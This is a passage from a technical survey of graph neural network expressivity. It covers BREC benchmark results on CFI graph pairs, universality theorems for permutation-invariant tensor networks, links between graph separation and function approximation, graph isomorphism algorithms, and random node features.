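At radius 3, the method separates all 300 pairs outside the CFI group but no CFI pairs. At radius 6, it separates at least 85 CFI pairs. A small radius is therefore enough to explain why two-hop neighbourhoods separate no CFI pairs.

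It explains less about the trained subgraph networks, most of which used a radius of 6 or 8. An exact version of SUN with radius 6 separates 232 pairs. SUN cannot separate any pair that 3-WL does not, and 3-WL separates 210 pairs outside the CFI group, so at least 22 of the 232 are CFI pairs. The trained network separated 13 CFI pairs with the same radius. With radius 8, an exact version of SSWL_P separates at least 52 CFI pairs, and the trained network separated 38.

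PPGN has no radius at all, since every layer combines information along detours through every vertex of the graph. It could still fail if it had too few layers. Wang and Zhang counted how many pairs the exact 3-WL test separates after each round:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 193 | 209 | 217 | 264 | 270 |

The test separates at least 54 of the 60 CFI pairs after four rounds and all 60 after five. PPGN had five layers, so having too few layers probably doesn't explain its score of 23. Wang and Zhang suggest that additional layers may reduce performance by over-smoothing, in which the states become more and more alike. They tried several numbers of layers and five worked best, which is consistent with over-smoothing but also with other causes, such as rounding errors that build up from layer to layer.

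Adding layers helped little in a later experiment with simpler networks. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) supplied message-passing networks with distances such as the effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between two vertices if every edge is a resistor. A single layer was enough to separate most of the BREC pairs that 3-WL can separate but colour refinement cannot. The networks separated only 3% to 6% of the CFI pairs, regardless of the number of layers.

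There is stronger evidence that rounding limited PPGN. Its average outputs for two sets of copies of the same graph differed by more than 0.1 in 107 of 400 cases, although they would be equal in exact arithmetic. Wang and Zhang also tried a single threshold for all pairs, equal to the largest distance between copies of the same graph. With that threshold, PPGN separated no pairs, while I²-GNN still separated 281. Repeated matrix products can produce very large numbers with correspondingly large rounding errors, which could hide a small difference between two CFI graphs.

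### FloydNet reaches the theoretical limit

FloydNet (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026), a network with the same theoretical limit as PPGN, has since separated all 60 CFI pairs within reach of 3-WL. It keeps a state $R_{ik}$ for every ordered pair of vertices. To update $R_{ik}$, it applies a linear map to each of $R_{ij}$ and $R_{jk}$, adds the results, and takes a weighted average of these sums over all vertices $j$. An attention mechanism sets the weights by comparing each sum with the current $R_{ik}$. This follows the update pattern of 2-FWL, and Yu and colleagues prove that FloydNet cannot separate more graphs than 2-FWL can.

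In general, FloydNet may separate fewer pairs of graphs than the 3-WL test, because it uses a weighted average, which does not change if every item occurs twice. This does not affect the results on BREC, because colour refinement fails on every pair there. The two graphs in a pair therefore have the same number of vertices, and the average runs over the same number of items in both, so the proportions determine the counts. FloydNet separated exactly the same 270 pairs as the 3-WL test.

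For BREC, FloydNet had 32 layers, and each state consisted of only two numbers, computed in double precision. Its results show that neither the size of the graphs nor a large number of layers prevents a network from separating the 60 pairs. It is less clear which of its differences from PPGN allowed it to separate them, since these include the update rule, depth and width.

FloydNet also has versions for triples and 4-tuples, which follow 3-FWL and 4-FWL. The table shows their scores and the computation one layer needs for a graph with 198 vertices, the largest size in BREC.

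| Network | Regular (140) | CFI (100) | Total (400) | States | Combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FloydNet (pairs) | 50 | 60 | 270 | 39,204 | 7.8 million |
| 3-FloydNet (triples) | 140 | 80 | 380 | 7.8 million | 1.5 billion |
| 4-FloydNet (4-tuples) | 140 | 99 | 399 | 1.5 billion | 304 billion |

Each version again matches its exact test pair by pair. The base graph of the one remaining CFI pair must therefore have treewidth at least 5, and 5-tuples would be the next step. On a graph with 198 vertices, one layer of 4-FloydNet would need about 25 GB just to store the states, assuming two double-precision numbers per state. Yu and colleagues describe the versions for larger tuples as a proof of concept without optimised code.

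One method separates almost all the CFI pairs, but it becomes impractical on larger graphs. An algorithm that is given the groups of vertices can separate every pair in linear time by checking a parity.

Networks that need less compute still miss most CFI pairs. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) tested a transformer called PPGT with the standard BREC procedure, and it separated 24 CFI pairs and 234 pairs in total. Other methods have raised the total by adding features. According to *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026), a 2024 network that combines PPGN with homomorphism counts separates 305 pairs (76.25%). Yu and colleagues added features from KP-GNN to FloydNet, which raised its total by 56 pairs to 326. The whole gain was in the regular group, and the CFI score stayed at 60.

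In *Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy*, Raj, Coyle and colleagues (2026) tested a network designed for quantum computers on CFI pairs from outside BREC, simulating it on ordinary computers. The network assigns states to sets of $j$ vertices. They prove that for $j$ from 2 to 4, with enough layers and a suitable encoding of the input, almost any choice of weights lets the network separate exactly the graphs that a version of $j$-WL on sets separates, so in exact arithmetic it would not need training to separate such a pair.

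### What the CFI score and the total measure

For a network on $k$-tuples, the CFI score measures how close the implementation comes to its theoretical limit, which is 60 pairs for 2-FWL, 80 for 3-FWL and 99 for 4-FWL. A lower score means that the network loses information in practice. For a network that works with small neighbourhoods, the score mainly measures whether information can travel across the whole graph. A network with a low CFI score can still separate other hard graphs. For example, KP-GNN separates only 11 CFI pairs, but it separates 56 regular pairs that 3-WL cannot.

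The total weights each group of pairs by its size. I²-GNN separates 281 pairs and ranks above the exact 3-WL test, which separates 270. If all four groups had equal weight, 3-WL would be slightly ahead, at 73.9% against 73.1%. The 160 basic and extension pairs hardly affect the ranking of the stronger methods, because almost all of these methods separate all 160.

A high total does not require a neural network either. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* computed standard numerical properties of each graph, such as the radius and the mean time a random walk takes to go from one vertex to another and back. These properties require no training, yet they separated more pairs than any network in the paper's comparison, and only the exact two-hop neighbourhoods separated more.

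Totals from different papers are not always comparable. *Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning* (2025) removed ten pairs that include disconnected graphs and scored the remaining 390. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) computed its graph descriptors in double precision and checked them on three renumberings instead of using the $T^2$ test. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) used the official procedure but stopped after the first 260 pairs because highly symmetric graphs took too much time and memory. Its network separated 56 of those pairs, which include none of the CFI pairs.

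On one graphics card, a full evaluation took Wang and Zhang 15 minutes for the fastest subgraph network and 52 hours for OSAN.

Because BREC trains and tests each network on the same two graphs, neither score measures generalisation. A network that separates 399 pairs does so with 399 sets of weights, none of which has to work on a second pair. The network also only has to give the two graphs different outputs, which need not approximate any particular function of the graph.

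## Universality theorems for permutation-symmetric networks

A family of networks is universal if it can approximate every continuous invariant function as closely as we like on a compact set of inputs. A set of matrices is compact if the entries of its matrices are bounded and it contains its limit points. Theorems from 1989 established universality for ordinary perceptrons, where the functions need not be invariant. General theorems for graphs followed in 2019, for networks that attach numbers to $k$-tuples of vertices.

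### Linear layers that commute with renumbering

A tensor of order $k$ on $n$ vertices is an array with one number for every $k$-tuple of vertices, so it has $n^k$ entries. A list of vertex values has order 1, and an adjacency matrix has order 2. Renumbering the vertices by a permutation $\sigma$ moves the entry at $(i_1, \dots, i_k)$ to $(\sigma(i_1), \dots, \sigma(i_k))$.

An invariant tensor network alternates linear maps with a fixed non-linear function, such as ReLU, that acts on every entry separately. A linear map may change the order of the tensor, but it must be equivariant, meaning that renumbering the graph's nodes before the map gives the same result as renumbering them after it. Finally, an invariant linear map produces a few numbers, and a perceptron turns them into the prediction.

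Equivariance leaves few weights to choose. A linear map between $n \times n$ matrices has the form

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} W_{ij,kl}\, X_{kl},$$

with $n^4$ weights. To be equivariant, it must satisfy $W_{ij,kl} = W_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j),\,\sigma(k)\sigma(l)}$ for every $\sigma$. A permutation can take four indices to any other four that have the same equalities among them, so $W$ has one free value for each pattern of equalities. There are 15 patterns, from "all equal" to "all different". For maps from order $k$ to order $l$, the number of weights is the Bell number $b(k+l)$, which counts the ways of dividing $k+l$ objects into groups. As Keriven and Peyré (2019), in *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, point out, this number does not depend on $n$, so the same weights can run on graphs of every size.

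Order 3 is enough to count triangles. From the adjacency matrix $A$, an equivariant linear map produces the tensor with entries $A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ik}$. The network then computes

$$t(G) = \tfrac16 \sum_{i,j,k} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ik} - 2\big).$$

A term equals 1 if $i$, $j$ and $k$ form a triangle and 0 otherwise, and each triangle appears in six orders. The result is 2 for the two triangles and 0 for the hexagon.

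Order-2 networks are not universal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* that these networks cannot distinguish two regular graphs of equal size and degree. Every layer's output is a weighted sum of the identity matrix, $A$ and the all-ones matrix, with the same weights for both graphs. The matrix-product network fails on the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph for a similar reason, but order-2 networks do not multiply matrices, so here it is enough that all rows of $A$ have the same sum.

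### The theorems of 2019

The theorem in Maron, Fetaya and colleagues (2019), *On the Universality of Invariant Networks*, covers more than graphs. Let $\Gamma$ be any group of permutations of $N$ input coordinates, let $f: \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}$ be a continuous function that no permutation in $\Gamma$ changes, and let $K$ be a compact set of inputs. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\Gamma$-invariant tensor network $F$ with

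$$|F(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in K.$$

For graphs with $n$ vertices, the coordinates are the entries of the adjacency matrix, and $\Gamma$ consists of the $n!$ renumberings of the vertices. The number of vertices is fixed, and the network may use high-order tensors.

The proof builds the network from polynomials.

1. Approximate $f$ by a polynomial, and average this polynomial over all permutations in $\Gamma$. The average is invariant and no less accurate, provided that the first approximation also holds on all permuted copies of $K$.
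2. Write the average as a weighted sum of basic invariant polynomials. Each of these adds up all the monomials that permutations turn into one another. The triangle count $\tfrac16\sum A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{ki}$ is an example of degree 3.
3. For a basic polynomial of degree $k$, use a linear layer to bring the $k$ factors of each monomial together at one position of an order-$k$ tensor. A perceptron multiplies them approximately, and the last layer adds up the products.

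The tensor order can stay bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even though higher accuracy may need polynomials of higher degree. A theorem of Emmy Noether implies that finitely many invariant polynomials generate all the others, and for permutations of $N \geq 3$ coordinates there is a generating set of degree at most $N(N-1)/2$. The tensors only have to produce these generators, and the final perceptron combines them.

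Tensors of order $N(N-1)/2$ are far too large to use in practice. An undirected graph on six vertices has 15 pairs of vertices, and so at least 15 coordinates. With $N = 15$ the bound is 105, and a tensor of that order has about $10^{123}$ entries. Chen and colleagues quote the bound with $n$ as the number of vertices, which makes it look much smaller.

Keriven and Peyré proved a second theorem, for networks with a single hidden layer:

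$$f(G) = c + \sum_{s=1}^{S} R_s\Big(\rho\big(C_s + L_s(G)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L_s$ is an equivariant linear map into tensors of order $k_s$, $C_s$ is an equivariant offset, $\rho$ is the non-linear function, and $c$ is a constant. The output map $R_s$ is linear and is either invariant, or equivariant with one output per vertex. The triangle counter has this form, with $S = 1$ and $k_1 = 3$. The table compares the conditions of the two theorems.

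| | Maron and colleagues | Keriven and Peyré |
|---|---|---|
| Target function | continuous and invariant | continuous and invariant, or equivariant with one number per vertex |
| Symmetries | any group of permutations | all renumberings of the vertices |
| Inputs | a compact set, one graph size | edge weights of bounded size, at most $n_{\max}$ vertices |
| Non-linear function | any that makes perceptrons universal | the same, if also locally Lipschitz |
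| Number of terms or channels | as many as needed | as many as needed |
| Tensor order | at most $N(N-1)/2$ over $N$ coordinates | finite, but without a bound |

A function is locally Lipschitz if its slope stays bounded on every bounded interval, as it does for ReLU and the sigmoid. In Keriven and Peyré's theorem, a single network with fixed weights covers all graph sizes up to $n_{\max}$. The number of weights does not depend directly on $n_{\max}$, but it rises quickly with the order of the network's terms. In the invariant case, a term of order 3 has 62 weights and a term of order 6 has 4,546.

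### The Stone-Weierstrass argument

Keriven and Peyré's proof uses the Stone-Weierstrass theorem. An algebra of functions is a set of functions closed under addition, multiplication and scaling by real numbers. Let $X$ be a compact space, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be an algebra of continuous real functions on $X$ that includes the constants. Then $\mathcal{A}$ can approximate every continuous function on $X$ if and only if it separates points, meaning that for any two distinct points of $X$, some function in $\mathcal{A}$ takes different values at them. For example, the polynomials on $[0,1]$ separate points because the function $x$ takes a different value at each point.

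For graphs, the argument runs as follows.

1. Treat each isomorphism class as one point. Because the number of vertices and the edge weights are bounded, these points form a compact space.
2. Make the family closed under multiplication. The sum of two one-layer networks is again such a network, but the product need not be. Since $(\sum_i a_i)(\sum_j b_j) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j$, it is enough to allow products of hidden tensors. If the factors have orders $k_1$ and $k_2$, the product has order $k_1 + k_2$.
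3. Show that the enlarged family separates any two non-isomorphic graphs. A very steep sigmoid counts the entries above a threshold, which determines the number of vertices and the multiset of edge weights. Sums over all numberings of products of entries then determine the matrix up to renumbering.
4. Remove the products again. For the cosine, $\cos a \cos b = \tfrac12\cos(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos(a-b)$, so a product of hidden tensors is already a sum of one-layer networks. Approximating the cosine by another non-linear function extends the result to that function.

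The proof shows that suitable weights exist without limiting the number of terms or the order of the tensors.

Homomorphism counts simplify the second and third steps. The count for a disjoint union of two patterns is the product of their separate counts, so weighted sums of counts form an algebra. László Lovász proved that two graphs with equal counts for every pattern are isomorphic, so the algebra also separates points. *A Simple Proof of the Universality of Invariant/Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) uses this idea and needs only a very restricted kind of linear layer.

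Universality for equivariant functions requires a further condition. In a path on three vertices, an equivariant function must give the two ends the same value, but it can give the middle vertex a different one. A universal family must therefore be able to give different values to any two vertices when no symmetry of the graph maps one to the other. Keriven and Peyré proved a new version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem with this condition. Their proof sorts the outputs by size, so it does not extend to functions that return a matrix. The proof by homomorphism counts covers tensor outputs of any order.

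### How high the tensor order must be

Ravanbakhsh (2020), in *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that order $n$ is enough for graphs with $n$ vertices, using networks with one hidden layer. The paper also proves a bound below $N \log_2 N$ for any group of permutations of $N$ coordinates. Order $n$ is enough for graphs because an $n$-tuple of distinct vertices is a complete numbering of the graph. At the position of each numbering, the hidden layer can compute what an ordinary neural network would compute from the graph numbered that way. The output layer then averages over all $n!$ numberings. With six vertices the tensor has $6^6 = 46{,}656$ entries, but with 20 vertices it has about $10^{26}$.

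The result is unsurprising, because averaging the output of any ordinary universal network over all node numberings makes it invariant. Keriven and Peyré describe this as trivial and of little practical interest.

In the other direction, Maron and colleagues proved a lower bound for the alternating group, which consists of the permutations made up of an even number of swaps. Universal networks for this group on $N$ coordinates need tensors of order at least $(N-2)/2$. The argument is that an even permutation can take any $N-2$ distinct coordinates to any others, swapping the remaining two if necessary. Linear maps between tensors of low order therefore satisfy the same constraints as for the group of all permutations, and a low-order network is invariant under every permutation. The polynomial

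$$V(x) = \prod_{i<j} (x_i - x_j)$$

does not change under even permutations, but a single swap reverses its sign. A low-order network gives the same output before and after the swap, so on one of the two inputs its error is at least $|V(x)|$.

This bound does not apply to the renumbering of graphs. Keriven and Peyré credit the same paper with a general lower bound of $n^d$, where $d$ is the order of the input tensor, but the paper's theorem does not establish such a bound.

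The CFI pairs give a lower bound on the tensor order that universality on graphs requires. A network whose tensors all have order at most $k$, for $k \geq 2$, cannot distinguish graphs that $k$-WL cannot. The stable colour of a $k$-tuple determines how often each colour occurs among the tuples we get by replacing some of its entries. By the induction used for message passing, tuples of equal colour then have equal entries in every layer. Some graphs with $n$ vertices have Weisfeiler-Leman dimension at least about $0.0105n$, so the necessary order grows linearly with $n$ and lies between about $0.0105n$ and $n$.

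### Separating all graphs and approximating all functions

Chen and colleagues showed that approximating all invariant functions and separating all non-isomorphic graphs are nearly the same task. When graphs have $n$ vertices and features from a finite set, there are only finitely many of them.

Suppose first that a family can approximate every invariant function, and let $G$ and $H$ be non-isomorphic graphs. The function that is 1 on graphs isomorphic to $G$ and 0 on all others is invariant. A network that approximates it to within 0.1 returns at least 0.9 on $G$ and at most 0.1 on $H$, so it separates them.

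For the converse, suppose that for any two non-isomorphic graphs some network in the family gives different outputs. Fix a graph $G$. For each isomorphism class other than its own, choose a network $h_i$ that separates $G$ from that class, and let

$$D_G(H) = \sum_i |h_i(H) - h_i(G)|.$$

This sum is 0 exactly when $H$ is isomorphic to $G$. If $\delta$ is its smallest non-zero value, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - D_G(H)/\delta)$ is 1 on the class of $G$ and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying each such function by the target's value on its class, then summing over all classes, reproduces the target exactly. Since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, the construction adds only two layers to the original networks. For features that vary continuously, Chen and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem with three extra layers.

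The construction can be very wide. Graphs on six vertices fall into 156 isomorphism classes, so it uses up to 156 functions, each with up to 155 comparisons. Graphs on ten vertices fall into about 12 million classes.

### Relative universality

Networks of practical size do not separate all graphs, so they cannot be universal in this sense. They may still be able to approximate every continuous function that their separating power allows. Two inputs are equivalent for a family of networks if every network in the family gives them the same output. Any function the family can approximate must take equal values on equivalent inputs. The family is relatively universal if it can approximate every continuous function with this property.

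In *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, Azizian and Lelarge (2020) proved the first approximation guarantees of this kind for practical invariant and equivariant graph networks. They also showed that networks with matrix multiplication were the most expressive architectures proposed until then for a given tensor order. Floris Geerts and Juan Reutter later developed a broader account.

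Peyré (2026), in *Universality and invariance*, studies message-passing networks on graphs with at most $N$ vertices, no edge weights, and vertex features from a compact set. The networks add up messages in each of $L$ rounds, and their message, update and readout functions are ReLU perceptrons of any width. All networks in this family give two graphs the same output exactly when colour refinement gives the graphs the same colour counts after $L$ rounds. The family can approximate every continuous function that takes equal values on any two graphs with the same counts.

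The readout makes the approximation possible. If we run two message-passing networks side by side and join their final vectors, a perceptron can approximate any continuous function of the joint vector, including the product of the two original outputs. The functions that the family can approximate therefore form an algebra. Merging equivalent inputs into single points gives a compact space on which the algebra separates points, so the Stone-Weierstrass theorem applies. The result does not cover networks of fixed width, networks that average over neighbours, or graph convolutional networks that divide by degrees.

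Separation is not sufficient without such a readout. Peyré's example is the family of functions $ax + b$ on the interval $[0, 1]$. The function $x$ separates any two points, but the family cannot approximate $x^2$. For the error $e(x) = x^2 - ax - b$, the terms with $a$ and $b$ cancel in

$$e(0) - 2e(\tfrac12) + e(1) = \tfrac12.$$

The left-hand side is at most four times the largest value of $|e|$, so the error reaches at least $\tfrac18$ somewhere. The line $x - \tfrac18$ attains this bound.

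The same thing happens in neural networks. Pacini, Santin and colleagues (2025), in *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*, found networks with one hidden layer that separate all unordered collections of numbers but cannot approximate every invariant function of them. In the simplest case, every output has the form $\varphi(x_1) + \dots + \varphi(x_n)$. Such sums determine the collection, since we can choose $\varphi$ to count how often any given number occurs. But for two numbers in $[0,1]$, every function $f(x_1, x_2) = \varphi(x_1) + \varphi(x_2)$ satisfies

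$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0,$$

while the same expression for the product $x_1 x_2$ equals 1. The error is therefore at least $\tfrac14$, and the choice $\varphi(x) = \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac18$ attains it. A perceptron after the sum removes the problem, because $x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\big((x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1^2+x_2^2)\big)$ is a function of two such sums.

Later that year, Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* that a fully connected readout makes invariant networks relatively universal for any finite group of permutations.

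Equivariant networks require a finer condition. Suppose a network computes $F(x)_i = \varphi(x_i)$ for each $i$. With $\varphi(x) = x$, the whole output separates any two inputs, but the $i$-th output depends only on $x_i$, so the network cannot approximate an equivariant function such as $G(x)_i = x_1 + \dots + x_n$. The condition must therefore specify which inputs the family can separate at each output position. The second 2025 paper calls this entry-wise separability. It shows that equivariant networks can approximate every continuous equivariant function that, at each position, takes equal values on inputs the family cannot separate there, provided the networks have suitable output layers or are deep enough that further layers separate no more inputs.

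### The smallest possible error

If a family cannot distinguish $x$ and $y$, each of its functions has $f(x) = f(y)$. For any target $g$,

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le |g(x) - f(x)| + |f(y) - g(y)|,$$

so at least one of the two errors on the right is as large as half of $|g(x) - g(y)|$. For triangle counts on the two triangles and the hexagon, this gives the error of 1 found earlier, and a network that returns 1 for both graphs attains it.

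| Target function | Pair of graphs | Values | Networks | Least worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | two triangles, hexagon | 2 and 0 | message passing | 1 |
| Connected components | two triangles, hexagon | 2 and 1 | message passing | 0.5 |
| Length of the shortest cycle | two triangles, hexagon | 3 and 6 | message passing | 1.5 |
| Five-membered rings | bicyclopentyl, decalin | 2 and 0 | message passing | 1 |
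| Sets of four mutually adjacent vertices | rook's graph, Shrikhande graph | 8 and 0 | matrix products on pairs | 4 |

The error can grow with the size of the graph. In the larger version of the first pair, one graph consists of two cliques of $k$ vertices each and the other contains no triangles. For $k = 10$ the triangle counts are 240 and 0, so every message-passing network is wrong by at least 120 on one of these 20-vertex graphs.

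On a finite set of graphs, the bound is tight for a relatively universal family. For each class of equivalent graphs, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint between the smallest and largest target values. A relatively universal family can approximate these midpoints arbitrarily well, so the smallest possible worst-case error over the whole set is half the largest difference between target values within a class. The average error over a dataset can be much smaller, since it depends on how often equivalent graphs with different target values occur.

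### What the theorems leave open

None of these results gives a practical bound on the size of the network. The Stone-Weierstrass argument does not give the number of terms needed for a given accuracy, and the explicit constructions use either tensors of very high order or a separate function for each isomorphism class. Some lower bounds come from the theory of distributed computing. Jegelka reports that deterministic message-passing networks with a unique identifier at each vertex can detect cycles or compute the diameter only if the number of rounds times the length of the states grows at least in proportion to $n/\log n$. Random vertex features avoid high-order tensors but make the output random.

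No single tensor network can be universal for graphs of all sizes. If its tensors have order at most $k$, it gives the same output on both graphs of any CFI pair whose base graph has treewidth at least $k$. A function that is 1 on the twisted graphs and 0 on the untwisted ones is invariant, but the network's error is at least 0.5 on at least one graph of each such pair. The compactness condition excludes this case by limiting the number of vertices. For functions that depend only on colour refinement, recurrent networks can cover graphs of all sizes.

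The theorems show that good weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Keriven and Peyré trained their one-layer networks on 14,000 graphs with 5 or 10 vertices to predict either the diameter of each graph or the greatest distance from each vertex to any other. The graphs were complete graphs, stars, cycles, paths and wheels with random edge weights. Adding more terms soon stopped reducing the error on new graphs, and too many terms sometimes increased it slightly because training became harder. Raising the tensor order from 1 to 3 helped much more. This agrees with the role of tensor order in the theory, although the experiment cannot distinguish limits on what the small networks could represent from failures of training.

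Universality does not imply good predictions on new graphs either. If we sum the functions constructed in the proof by Chen and colleagues over only the graphs in a training set, the resulting network fits every training label exactly, even if the labels are random, but returns 0 on every graph that is not isomorphic to a training graph. To study generalisation, we therefore have to consider the data and the training method as well as the architecture.

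### Running time and graph isomorphism

A network that separates all non-isomorphic graphs with $n$ vertices solves the graph isomorphism problem for graphs of that size. If such a network existed for every $n$, with size and numerical precision polynomial in $n$ and weights computable in polynomial time, then graph isomorphism would be solvable in polynomial time. Tensor networks of a fixed order run in polynomial time, but they fail to separate some CFI pairs.

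The table shows how far the best general algorithms are from polynomial time. Babai's quasipolynomial algorithm, published as *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (2015), needed a correction in one recursive step. The running time given for the corrected version comes from Harald Helfgott's analysis.

| Algorithm | Running time |
|---|---|
| Best general bound from 1983 | $\exp(O(\sqrt{n \log n}))$ |
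| Babai, corrected version | $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$ |
| Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz | $\exp(O((\log n)^2)) = n^{O(\log n)}$ |
| Any polynomial-time algorithm | $\exp(O(\log n)) = n^{O(1)}$ |

Babai's method repeatedly creates smaller auxiliary problems. The algorithm that Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz published in November 2026 passes on to these problems the information it has already found about the possible symmetries, which also lets it use local tests of constant size. Du had stated the same bound in an earlier preprint, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz describe an infinite family of graphs on which one of Du's tests fails, along with other gaps in the argument.

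Even this algorithm does not directly provide a separating network, because it takes two graphs and decides whether they are isomorphic. An invariant network takes one graph and must return a value that no non-isomorphic graph shares. A canonical form would provide such a value, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz treat computing one as a separate task, for which Babai has a quasipolynomial algorithm. As of early December 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm is known for either task.

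## Random node features and the EXP dataset

Giving every vertex a random number as an extra feature lets an ordinary message-passing network distinguish graphs that colour refinement cannot. Vertices then rarely start in the same state, so a state can record which vertex a message came from.

Three rounds are enough to tell the two triangles from the hexagon. From any vertex of either graph there are eight walks of three steps, and the network can collect the random numbers of the vertices where they end. In a triangle, two of the eight walks return to the start, so the network collects the vertex's own number. In the hexagon, all eight end at one of the two neighbours or at the opposite corner. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020), in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, describe this test and draw the numbers from the 100 values 0, 0.01, ..., 0.99. The test fails in the hexagon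 only if one of those three vertices has the same number as the starting vertex, which has a probability of about 3%.

Sato and colleagues prove that when vertex degrees have a fixed limit, graph neural networks with random node features can detect any pattern within a fixed distance of a vertex with high probability. The graph can be arbitrarily large, because their method draws the random numbers from the same distribution for every graph size. In one experiment, the networks had to find the vertices that lie in triangles in random graphs where every vertex has degree 3. The score was the probability of ranking a vertex in a triangle above one outside. GIN scored 0.500 without random features, which is chance, and 0.908 with them. On test graphs with 100 vertices, five times as many as in training, GIN with random features scored 0.926.

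### What happens to invariance

Let $R$ be the matrix of random numbers, with one row per vertex. The network is still invariant if we renumber the random numbers along with the graph, so $f(PAP^\top, PR) = f(A, R)$. But each run draws a new $R$, and two runs on the same graph can give different answers. If the rows are independent and have the same distribution, $PR$ has the same distribution as $R$. The outputs for $A$ and $PAP^\top$ therefore have the same distribution too, and in particular the same average:

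$$\mathbb{E}\, f(PAP^\top, R) = \mathbb{E}\, f(A, R).$$

This property is called invariance in expectation. With random features, different outputs no longer prove that two graphs are non-isomorphic. *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2020) treats each graph as a set of randomised graphs, so distinguishing two graphs means telling two sets apart.

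A simple triangle counter shows how much the output can vary. Draw the numbers $r_v$ independently from the standard normal distribution, sum over neighbours three times, multiply the result at each vertex by the vertex's own number, and add everything up:

$$Z = \tfrac16 \sum_{v} r_v\,(A^3 r)_v.$$

The product $r_v r_w$ averages 0 when $v$ and $w$ are different nodes and 1 when they are the same, so the mean of $Z$ is the number of triangles, which is 2 for the two triangles and 0 for the hexagon. The standard deviation is $\tfrac16\sqrt{2 \cdot 132} \approx 2.7$ for both graphs, where 132 is the number of closed walks of six steps. A single run therefore gives little information, but averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.27. Checking whether two numbers are equal is much more reliable, but the network has to learn to do this in training.

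In *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning*, Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025) describe a graph by random depth-first searches, each of which visits every vertex. On sparse graphs of bounded degree, a number of searches proportional to $\log n$ covers all edges with high probability. As with random node features, the output is invariant only in expectation.

Breaking the symmetry helps when the task is to select vertices. In a complete graph, any single vertex is a dominating set, but a deterministic network gives all vertices the same output, so it must select all or none. For graphs of maximum degree 3, the best guarantee for GIN is a dominating set at most 4 times the minimum size. Sato and colleagues use random features to lower this factor to about 2.08 with high probability.

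### The universality theorem

Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, proved that message-passing networks with random features and a global readout are universal in a probabilistic sense. Let $f$ be any invariant function on unweighted graphs with at most $n$ vertices. For all $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$ there is a network whose random output $\mathcal{N}(G)$ satisfies

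$$\Pr\big(|\mathcal{N}(G) - f(G)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every such graph } G.$$

One random number per vertex is enough. The proof has four steps.

1. Turn the numbers into colours. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $cn^2$ equal parts, where $c$ is $2/\delta$ rounded up, and colour each vertex by the part its number falls in. Two given vertices get the same colour with probability $1/(cn^2)$. There are fewer than $n^2$ pairs, so all colours differ with probability at least $1 - 1/c$. A further $1/c$ allows for numbers too close to a boundary for the network to classify clearly.
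2. Describe the coloured graph in C², the two-variable counting logic. If all colours differ, it is enough to state that each colour occurs once and which pairs of colours are adjacent.
3. For a function with values 0 and 1, join the descriptions of all coloured graphs with value 1 by "or". A theorem by Pablo Barceló and colleagues turns the resulting formula into a message-passing network.
4. For other functions, build one such network for each value that $f$ takes, and add up their outputs weighted by those values.

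The deterministic universality theorems need high-order tensors, whereas this network stores only one state per vertex, though that state can be very long. With 20 vertices and $\delta = 0.1$, the first step alone uses 8,000 entries per vertex, and the formula in the third step can be exponentially long. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is prohibitively large and doubt that a much smaller one exists for arbitrary functions.

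If the network's functions are continuous, $\delta$ cannot be zero. The two triangles and the hexagon give the same output when all the random numbers are equal, so by continuity they give nearly the same output when the numbers are nearly equal. Numbers drawn uniformly from an interval have a small but positive probability of being nearly equal.

Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, study networks that output yes or no at a vertex and must give the same output for every choice of distinct identifiers. They prove that identifiers add nothing if the network sums over neighbours, uses continuous functions, and returns a positive number for yes and a negative one for no. For example, such a network cannot distinguish a triangle from a hexagon. Suppose it outputs yes at a vertex of a triangle with identifiers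 $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the identifiers around a hexagon are $a, b, c, a, b, c$, each vertex receives the same messages as in the triangle, so the number at the corresponding vertices is still positive. Because the functions are continuous, a small enough change can make all six identifiers different without changing the sign. The output in the hexagon is therefore also yes, and the same argument works for no.

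Identifiers do help if an output of 0 also counts as "no". A network could return the smallest difference between a vertex's identifier and the identifiers of the vertices it can reach in exactly three steps, which is positive in the hexagon and 0 in the triangle. With discontinuous functions, networks that sum over neighbours can express every property that depends only on a vertex's surroundings up to a fixed distance.

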